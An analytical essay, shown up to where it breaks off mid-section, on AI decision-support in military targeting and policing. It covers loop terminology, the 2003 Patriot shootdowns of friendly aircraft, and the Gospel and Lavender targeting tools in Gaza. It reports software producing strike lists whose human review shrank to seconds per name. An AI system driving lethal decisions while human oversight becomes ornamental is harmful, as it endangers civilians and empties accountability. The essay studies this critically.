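# AI decision-support and AI decision-making in targeting, arrest and lethal force: where the line lies

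## What it means for a machine to advise and for a person to decide

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to describe a situation, predict how it will develop or recommend a response, but leaves the action to a person. Armed forces use such systems to find and rank targets. Police forces and immigration agencies use them to identify suspects and work out whom to look for. Diplomats and lawyers usually treat these systems separately from autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

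Officials who use decision-support systems tend to say that the AI advises and a human decides. In March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, praised AI tools that sift data in seconds and added that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). A month later he told a Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop", as The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reported. Police forces make the same claim in narrower, legal terms. Under the NYPD's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), a face match can give investigators a lead but does not by itself justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant. The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, quotes the International Association of Chiefs of Police as calling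 a match "a strong clue, and nothing more".

In war, whether the claim is true affects which rules apply. States have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years, but decision-support is not a formal topic there because humans, in theory, make the targeting decisions, as Nadibaidze explains in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review new weapons for legality. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) conclude in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that this duty clearly covers autonomous weapons but less clearly covers decision-support software. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that it should cover software that is part of a weapon platform or that influences how forces use their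 weapons. So a state that describes its software as advisory keeps it out of the UN talks, and perhaps out of legal review as well.

In policing, the claim is meant to protect the suspect. American officers need probable cause, roughly a reasonable ground to believe that a person committed a crime, before they arrest that person. If a face match is only a lead, someone has to find other evidence first. But Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* describes a Washington Post investigation that found US police regularly make arrests on a match alone.

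### From aims to strikes, and from leads to arrests

The targeting cycle is the military term for the steps from setting aims, through finding and choosing targets, to carrying out the strike and assessing it. National doctrines divide the cycle differently. In a comparison that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun condense several public doctrines into four phases.

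1. *Aims.* Commanders set the goals of the campaign. Software had little direct part in this when Blanchard and Bruun wrote, and they call its use for high-level intent more of an aspiration than a reality, though wargaming software may shape the goals indirectly.
2. *Target identification.* Staff identify targets, put them on lists and choose the means of attack. A decision-support system can compare the record of a person's daily habits with those of known suspects and propose that person as a target if the two correlate. Other tools estimate the likely damage to civilians or suggest a munition.
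3. *Execution.* Forces find the target again and attack it. Software can track the target, alert an operator when it reaches a given place and show which weapons are available.
4. *Assessment.* Analysts judge what the attack achieved, and software can help them estimate the damage.

In practice the phases overlap, and staff move back and forth between them. Force is used only in execution, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three phases, which matters for the official claim. An officer who approves a strike may be choosing among targets that software picked from a much larger population, without seeing the ones it passed over. A human can therefore make the final decision even when software has done most of the selecting.

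The comparable sequence in policing and immigration enforcement runs from a lead to an identification, a stop, an arrest and then detention or removal from the country. Software is used early in this sequence. FedScoop's report on the AI inventory of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes language models that sort incoming tips and a tool called ELITE that extracts information for deportation officers from criminal records and warrants. For identification, the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* describes a system that compares an image, such as one from a doorbell camera, with a national library of custody photographs and lists the most similar faces. A trained operator decides whether any of them is a match and passes a likely one to an investigating officer, who makes further checks.

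During a stop, the same technology can lead much more directly from a match to action. Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to compare a person's biometric data with government records in the field. DHS policy prohibits enforcement based solely on a face match, but campaign groups allege in EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) that ICE treats the app's result as a definitive finding on immigration status. If the officer makes an arrest, the match becomes part of the grounds for it, and may be the only ground if nobody has corroborated it. Algorithms can also inform how an agency handles the person's case after the arrest. In a discussion that includes ICE's Hurricane Score algorithm, Lawfare argues that human review at the point of action matters only if it is a meaningful check rather than a formality.

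Policing has one advantage over military targeting, which is that a wrongly arrested person can still be released, usually by someone other than the arresting officer. After a strike, only the assessment phase of the targeting cycle remains, and it cannot undo the harm.

### Describing, predicting and recommending

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees that people wrote by hand. Developers now train these systems on data instead, which lets them process more drone video, intercepted calls or social media posts than any staff of analysts could.

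A decision-support system can do three things. It *describes* when it gathers, filters and flags information, for instance by marking every vehicle in a stream of satellite images. It *predicts* when it uses patterns in past data to forecast an event, such as the movement of enemy troops. It *recommends* when it ranks courses of action or makes a nomination, which is a proposal to treat a person, place or object as a target or suspect. When a nomination is based on a score, people set the threshold above which the system nominates. That choice settles part of the decision about every target in advance, and the person who made it is often not the one who decides on a particular target.

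A system may perform one of these functions or all three, and they do not form a hierarchy. A fault in one kind of system may not occur in another, so Wood and colleagues want critics to name the particular system they mean and avoid the word "AI" as far as they can. Description, like recommendation, seems to put pressure on the person who decides. A filter that leaves out a school next to a naval base affects the decision as much as a bad recommendation would, and it is harder to challenge because the person sees nothing on the screen to question.

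There are still serious reasons to want this software. Intelligence agencies collect more than people can read, and some targeting errors happen because nobody looked. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, cites targeting experts who hope more automation will help, for example by automatically checking a planned target against public maps and flagging anomalies for a human to examine.

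The best-known danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence or without looking for other evidence. Psychologists have studied it in experiments, and Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that it increases under pressure and stress, which are common in war.

### SIPRI's comparison with autonomous weapons

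Blanchard and Bruun compare the two kinds of system and find that they differ mostly in where a person exercises judgment and in what can stop a mistake before it harms someone.

| | Autonomous weapon system | AI decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the targeting cycle | Execution only | Potentially every phase |
| Choice of the particular target | The weapon applies target types that people fixed in advance | The user interprets the output and chooses |
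| Path from error to harm | Direct: a false identification leads to an attack unless something stops it | Indirect: harm follows only if a person accepts the output and acts on it |
| Legal judgment about the attack | Users make it before activation, and events may overtake it | Users make it with the system's output in front of them, and may lean on it too heavily |
| Main safeguards | Limits on target type, duration and area; a way to intervene | Users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard the output |

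The second row matters most. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has made a general decision to attack things of a certain type in a certain area, and the weapon turns it into particular attacks. A landmine does this too, so some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons although they contain no AI. With decision-support, the user still makes the particular decision. This difference matters legally because most requirements of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, apply to particular decisions. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and take precautions.

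It is less clear that the difference between advising and deciding is a difference between machines. Blanchard and Bruun say that a system's function can depend more on its configuration, the rules of engagement and the chain of command than on its intrinsic properties. The US Patriot missile battery, for example, has a manual mode and one in which it fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun also say that a decision-support system can become a "de facto" autonomous weapon without any change to its software, if speed and automation bias reduce the operator to passive approval. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a War on the Rocks commentary on the Iran war, goes further and claims that AI in targeting "reaches the verdict itself", faster than anyone can question it. That is too strong as a general claim, since a system that only flags vehicles reaches no verdict, but it does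 describe what Blanchard and Bruun fear.

### The loop, and what happens if the person does nothing

Most public argument on this subject uses the image of a decision loop. With a human *in the loop*, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts unless a human supervisor stops it, and Bode writes that the operator may have only a time-restricted veto. With the human *out of the loop*, the system finds, selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

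People use "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" loosely, but a simple test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. An operator is in the loop if fainting would prevent the missile from launching, and on the loop or out of it if the missile would launch anyway.

The test separates systems with a person in the loop from all others, but it doesn't distinguish between a person on the loop and a person out of it, and that may be right. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, treats that difference as one of degree. Its examples are the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which may permit human oversight but react so much faster than people that the oversight is worth little. The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon don't depend on the difference either. Under the American definition, which *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls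 the most commonly cited, a weapon is autonomous if it can engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a supervisor can stop it. *Meaningful Human Command* also reports a general view that autonomy is a spectrum rather than a binary property. That view is compatible with the test, because a system as a whole may be more or less autonomous in moving, sensing and choosing, while at any one step it either waits for a person or doesn't.

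The test also helps with official language. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and according to The Straits Times the new text discusses going beyond current practice, in which "a human initiates actions", to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Monitoring could mean that a person must approve each action, or that the person watches and may object. The phrase suggests the latter, which would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, but the quoted words do not settle which is meant.

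The test establishes a technical fact. An engineer can check it from how a system is set up on a given day, without knowing anything about the people who operate it. Three other things matter just as much to the people affected: how much time the reviewer has, what information the reviewer sees besides the nomination, and whether the reviewer is free to refuse. An engineer cannot determine these from the machine, because they depend on staffing, the pace that commanders demand and what happens to people who keep refusing. The loop terms do not capture them either. A supervisor on the loop who has ten minutes and a good view of the area may have more control than an analyst in the loop who has a few seconds per name.

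Many researchers therefore worry that a human in the loop can be there for show. Bode warns that such a person may be "ornamental". *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, mentions the concern that time pressure makes oversight more formal than meaningful. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

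In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer detected what looked like an American missile launch. The officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that the alarm was false and did not alert his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people have someone like Petrov in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. His case shows that a reviewer can reject a machine's output, but it is little evidence of how often reviewers do. Petrov was also judging a single alarm with enormous stakes, which is a very different job from working through a long list of names.

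### Four questions to ask of a case

*Does anything happen without a human act?* This is the do-nothing test, and the answer depends on the machine and its settings. Of the four questions, it has the easiest answer to verify, and it is the one officials most often answer when asked one of the others.

*Could the reviewer realistically have refused?* The evidence is institutional and includes the minutes spent on each decision, the other sources available to the reviewer, and the orders in force. The override rate, which is the share of a system's nominations that human reviewers reject, is useful but hard to interpret, because a rate near zero may mean that nobody is checking or that the nominations are good.

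States agree that humans are responsible for legal judgments in war and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. The Pentagon's revised doctrine likewise holds commanders responsible whatever automated tool they use. But tracing an error back to its source is difficult. Blanchard and Bruun point to the opacity of complex systems and to what ethicists call the problem of many hands, in which designers, data suppliers, analysts and commanders each contribute something, but no single contribution looks like the cause. An institution may also unfairly blame the person who pressed the button when that person had no real chance to refuse.

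Some people would object to a machine deciding who dies even if it made fewer mistakes than people do, its operators could override it, and a named commander answered for every error. They would say that a person is owed the judgment of another person. Others would say that we owe potential victims the lowest chance of a wrongful death, and that we should use a machine if it offers that. Testing the software or improving the review procedure cannot settle this disagreement.

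Whether a person took the final step before a killing and whether a person is responsible for it can have different answers. A landmine kills without any further human act, yet it may be clear who laid it and who must answer for it. An analyst who approves a strike in seconds has supplied the human act but may have contributed nothing beyond that approval.

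## One missile battery with two modes: the Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an air defence system that the US Army has fielded since 1984 to shoot down aircraft and missiles. In 2003 its software applied criteria that engineers had programmed, so it was not AI in the current sense. It is still a useful first case because the same battery can be set to fire only with its crew's approval or to fire automatically. Investigators have also published a good deal about how Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq.

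### How a battery detects, classifies and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station for its crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and Air Force controllers can authorise or withhold fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes how an engagement proceeds.

The radar detects an object, and the software classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The software uses the object's flight path and "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. Operators then add what they know from other sources and check the rules of engagement, the orders that define when they may fire. The decision to launch comes next, and the crew can still abort the missile in flight.

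Both modes use the same radar, launchers and missiles, but they differ at the decision to launch. In semi-automatic mode, which Blanchard and Bruun call manual, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic or "auto-fire" mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. By the do-nothing test, the crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the engagement logic of automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles that was meant to fight at the edge of space. Patriots work lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. When the Army first fielded the Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed that guidance in the 1991 Gulf War, because a person could not manage each step of an engagement with Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles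 in the time available. The Army came out of the war confident in the system. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode, and a member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2.48 am Kuwaiti time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq while a Patriot crew in Kuwait watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defence, so they fired. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado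 and instantly killed its pilot and navigator, whom the ministry's *Operations in Iraq* names as Kevin Main and David Williams.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the battery was in semi-autonomous mode and that its operator accepted the wrong classification and authorised the shot. This fits the British summary, in which the crew decided and launched. It fits less well with Hawley, who implies that Patriot units were already using automatic mode. But he also refers to an automatic mode for ballistic missiles. If crews could set that mode separately, a battery might have fired automatically at ballistic missiles while leaving other targets to its operators, which would reconcile the accounts.

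FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode". In the British summary, "autonomous" means that the battery was operating apart from its battalion headquarters, though a reader today would assume it means that the battery fired by itself. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

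So there was a human in the loop, and doing nothing would probably have saved the Tornado. The British board of inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But it is doubtful that the crew had a realistic chance to refuse. They believed a missile was heading for them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but neglected the specific threats from Iraq and how to spot a false alarm. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, doubts that even experienced operators could have done much better with so little time and information.

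Other people had shaped the decision long before that minute began. The programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The criteria set the threshold for classifying something as a missile, and a descending Tornado with no IFF reply met it. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Scharre, quoted in *Machine Failing*, adds that operational testing had already exposed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had fixed the problem or taught operators about it.

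### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. They had units put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Friendly aircraft were still in danger. On 25 March a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, though nobody was hurt.

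On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes this to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* explains that when several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like missiles. When the tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

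The interceptor carried its own seeker, which switched on as it neared the supposed target. Hawley believes that it found no missile and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18. Scharre considers this possible and says that Army investigators were still unsure. The pilot died. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

Under the do-nothing test, the shot depended on a human act, because if the tactical director had done nothing, the launchers would have stayed on standby and White would have lived. But the director did not intend the order as a decision to fire, and once a launcher was ready, the battery needed no further approval. Scharre writes that humans were in the loop for both shootdowns. For the F/A-18, this is true only in the sense that the missile would not have launched without someone's order. Even applied step by step, the test doesn't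 show whether people understand what their actions will set off.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted. In his view, the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do, and the board was judging with hindsight. He also doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

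### How much to trust the software

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight clear successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

However, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. At that ratio, a system that mistook one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would produce about as many false alarms as real ones. The board thought a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements shot down friendly aircraft, a share that Army investigators called unacceptable.

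An internal Army investigation cited by Scharre blamed a culture of "trusting the system without question". I would not conclude that crews should simply have trusted the machine less. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Hawley also warns that operators who trust automation too little could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

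The Patriot crews lacked a good way to tell when the software was likely to be wrong. Hawley blames training built around rote drills. The Army had shortened that training after 1991 while also reducing the experience of its crews. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. Blanchard and Bruun have a similar worry about passive approval, but Hawley had watched it happen.

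### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to ask permission, and Hawley says the order effectively removed the Patriot from combat. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

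The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. It also upgraded software and adjusted the displays and controls. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley disagreed a year later, writing that training was not much longer, crews still moved on before they became truly proficient, and similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley's account is more detailed and comes from inside the Army's research on the system, so it seems more reliable.

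### Configuration or design?

The events of 2003 support Blanchard and Bruun's view that how a system is configured and commanded can matter more to its role than its intrinsic properties. On 23 March a crew could launch at an apparent anti-radiation missile on its own judgment. By 2 April batteries could not launch until someone readied a launcher, but might then fire by themselves. After that date they needed the Air Force's permission to fire. Commanders made these changes within about two weeks by giving orders, without waiting for new software.

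One objection is that the mode switch is itself part of the technology. Commanders could choose automatic fire only because engineers had connected Safeguard's engagement logic to launchers. On this view, design determines which roles are possible, and orders select one. Blanchard and Bruun partly agree, since they want policymakers to examine a system's "affordances", the actions that its hardware and software allow, including any connection to a weapon.

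The F/A-18 case strengthens the reply, because the design also left out a role that commanders wanted. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it was all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" where operators could influence an engagement. Commanders who wanted a second look had to improvise one with the launchers' standby setting, which gave them a pause before automatic fire but did not require anyone to judge the target again. When the Defense Science Board called for more operator control, it said this would require changes to software and displays as well as training. *Machine Failing* traces the problem to at least 1985, when Raytheon, the main contractor, won a contract to modernise the software and left feedback and evaluation until development was nearly complete.

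The military was able to change some of the conditions for overseeing the Patriot after it was fielded. Almost overnight, the Air Force changed who could authorise a shot, and the Army changed its training. But neither could quickly give operators a mode that the engineers had not built. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, argues for certifying such systems before the Pentagon awards contracts. It goes too far, in the Patriot's case, when it claims that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in the field.

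The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A Patriot's design determined what it could do, while its settings and orders determined what it would do on a given night. Inspecting only the hardware would show that a Patriot could fire by itself, but not whether it was about to. Someone who read only the order to keep launchers on standby might wrongly conclude that a person would judge each target before a launch.

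*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, notes that a person must actively switch such weapons to automatic mode, and that they then work only within set parameters. It also argues that successive upgrades have left operators with smaller but harder jobs. Several short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. US policy exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from its special review of autonomous weapons, so it matters whether anyone can really supervise at that speed.

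Designers can prevent targeting software from firing by itself, whatever its users order, by giving it no link to a launcher. This doesn't ensure that anyone exercises judgment. According to Scharre, the Patriot that shot down the Tornado also needed a person's approval to fire, and its crew approved the launch within about a minute.

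## Lists of people to strike: Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military has used software in Gaza to suggest which buildings and people might be targets. This happens much earlier in the targeting cycle than the decision the Patriot crews faced in Iraq, where they had to judge one object on a radar screen. The two best-known tools, the Gospel and Lavender, cannot fire a weapon. Both the military and the officers who have criticised it say that a person approves each strike, but they disagree about how much that person does beforehand.

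Most of the public detail about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published with the Hebrew outlet Local Call in April 2024. Its sources are six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets. The Israeli military rejects their main claims.

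### What each tool does

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical objects as targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) say in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* that the system combines separate datasets to suggest objects more likely to be linked to an armed group, and that an analyst then researches those objects. The military first used it in operations in 2021. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the targeting division using it produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, whereas previously it had produced about 50 a year.

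According to the six officers, Lavender scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The military says Lavender is only a database.

"Where's Daddy?" is one of several programs that track people already on a list. It alerts a targeting officer when one of those people enters the family home. In the documentary *NAZA*, released in September 2026, Israeli soldiers also describe using children's words to confirm that a father is at home, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026).

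### From data to a strike, as the officers describe it

The process starts with surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Woodcock and Rehak say the data available to Israel includes phone locations, payments, drone footage and family relations. The two, a lawyer and a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender and humanitarian law in June 2026. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

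Lavender learned such features from data on known operatives and then searched for them in everyone else. Rehak calls this method positive-unlabeled learning, in which developers give the software confirmed examples of one group, here militants, and data on many people whose status is unknown. Without confirmed civilians for comparison, developers would find it hard to measure how often an ordinary civilian looks like a militant. Some of the examples may also have been wrong. One officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". This would raise the scores of people who communicate like civil defence workers.

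Someone has to set a threshold before a score makes anyone a target. B., a senior officer, said that Lavender nominated 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number changed constantly with the threshold. He said his unit lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. The 37,000 figure is therefore the number of people nominated at one threshold, not the number Israel attacked, which nobody has published.

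About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred nominations by hand and found that 90% of them had ties to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone. For alleged junior militants, the only remaining human check was that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. B. did this by listening to a voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, got through dozens a day and felt that he had "zero added value as a human".

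This check could catch a woman whom Lavender had listed by mistake, but not a civilian man. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

Officers then entered the names into tracking software, which alerted them when a man came home, usually at night. An officer then marked the house for bombing. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track, and one recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. Three of the officers said the air force used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive bombs. Two said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. For a battalion or brigade commander, it sometimes allowed more than 100.

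The six disagree on some points. A. remembered a limit of 20 for most of his service, while B. said it was 15 in the first week, fell to five and then rose again. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Some of these differences could come from working in different units, but they are still a reason to treat the figures as recollections rather than as a record of policy.

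### How a threshold decides: an invented example

Suppose 1,000,000 people live in a territory and 30,000 of them are fighters. Software scores everyone, and a commander must choose between two thresholds. The stricter one lists 90% of the fighters and wrongly lists 1% of everyone else. The looser one lists 95% of the fighters and wrongly lists 3% of everyone else.

| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
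|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 27,000 | 28,500 |
| Others on the list | 9,700 | 29,100 |
| Total | 36,700 | 57,600 |
| Share of the list who are not fighters | 26% | 51% |
| Fighters missed | 3,000 | 1,500 |

Because the 1% false alarm rate applies to 970,000 people, more than a quarter of those on the stricter list are not fighters. Lowering the threshold adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 others, or about 13 others for every extra fighter. The software does the same calculation in both cases, and the commander decides, before seeing any names, how many wrongly listed people to accept in order to catch another fighter.

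The 10% error rate that the officers reported is the share of the *list* that was wrong, as in the fourth row of the table, not the share of civilians whom Lavender wrongly listed. For a list with the 27,000 fighters above to be 90% right, the software could wrongly list only about 0.3% of everyone else. That would be impressive, but it would hold only for the threshold at which someone checked the sample. If officers later lowered the threshold on slow days, as B. said they did, the added names would probably have been less reliable than those in the sample.

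A second problem is that the sample tested for a broader category of people than the military's own rules allow it to strike. According to +972 Magazine, the staff checked whether people had an "affiliation with Hamas", which also runs Gaza's government and employs police officers and civil defence workers. The military's rules allow strikes on members of an armed group or people taking a direct part in hostilities. A nomination could therefore count as correct in the sample even if the law protected the person named.

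RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, found no sign that the military had a process for correcting the model while using it. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which reviewed the 2021 war, had noticed a related fault in the Gospel. Analysts had thrown away the intelligence on objects they decided were not targets, so the software had examples only of targets.

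### The military's account

The IDF responded in April 2024 with a statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people the military could attack.

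The IDF's longer statement of June 2024, last updated in October 2026, sets out the procedure its officers must follow. An analyst considers a suggestion from the Gospel and independently examines the sources behind it. The analyst may use Lavender to help identify a person as a target but cannot rely on it alone. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's conclusion. An operational commander, who is never the analyst, then decides whether to strike after hearing operational, legal and humanitarian considerations. Each strike requires its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

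On this account, the software makes the process more careful. An analyst who can see all the relevant sources in one place is less likely to miss the one that clears a suspect. The military made the same argument in a Washington Post report carried by NZ Herald, saying the tools had "minimised collateral damage". This is plausible in principle, but the military has not published error rates with and without the tools, so outsiders cannot check it.

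Both statements mostly describe what IDF directives require, while the officers describe what people did. The directives could require an independent examination even if a few officers, with hundreds of names waiting at five in the morning, did not carry one out. But the accounts also conflict over what was allowed, because the officers say that the army authorised the shortcuts and the IDF says that its rules do not permit them.

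The two sides also contradict each other about what the software does. The best evidence against the military comes from one of its own officers. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Col. Yoav", described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. +972 Magazine obtained the footage and the slides. Yoav did not name Lavender, so he may have meant another tool, but his description is difficult to reconcile with the military's denial that it uses any AI to predict who is a militant. He also said that people "of flesh and blood" make the final decisions, as the military still maintains.

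### What later reporting confirmed and corrected

Nobody now disputes that the tools exist. IEMed (2025), a yearbook on the Mediterranean region, describes the same division, with the Gospel used for fixed targets and Lavender for people, and says that the resulting profiles are analysed before any strike.

The evidence on civilian casualty limits has become stronger. Great Reporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) summarises a separate investigation that drew on dozens of military records and more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation traced the change in limits to an order issued at 1 pm on 7 October 2023, which let mid-ranking officers approve attacks on low-ranking fighters that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The military acknowledges that commanders used numerical thresholds, but says the thresholds determined how senior the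 approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive.

The film *NAZA* adds testimony from 24 anonymous witnesses from the military. Its title is a Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage, and one witness says "twenty NAZA" became the benchmark for junior Hamas members. The film provides less independent confirmation than the number of witnesses suggests. Its co-director, Yuval Abraham, had already reported many of its claims in +972 Magazine, and the Guardian co-produced it after publishing the six officers' testimony in 2024. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the witnesses discuss many subjects, so they do not all support one another, and that the film-makers did not ask the military to respond before release. The film-makers say they checked testimony against classified documents.

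The most extreme figure in the film *NAZA*, 500 civilian deaths approved as a risk of striking a single target, comes from one witness. The military denies approving any such strike and denies letting AI select targets (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*).

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the claim in early reporting that operators had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". They think that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. But they make the point in a footnote, call the controversy beyond the scope of their paper and cite a single source from 2024. Their footnote gives no reason to think that B. misremembered his own working day, though it does give a reason not to generalise from his 20 seconds to every unit and every month of the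 war.

By April 2024, the officers said the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes. They cited American pressure, and said the databases had become less useful because most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed and most residents were displaced.

### What the law asks of the person who approves

The main rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Israel has not joined it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards these rules as customary law, which binds every state. They apply to anyone who plans or decides on an attack, which under Israeli procedure could include the analyst as well as the commander.

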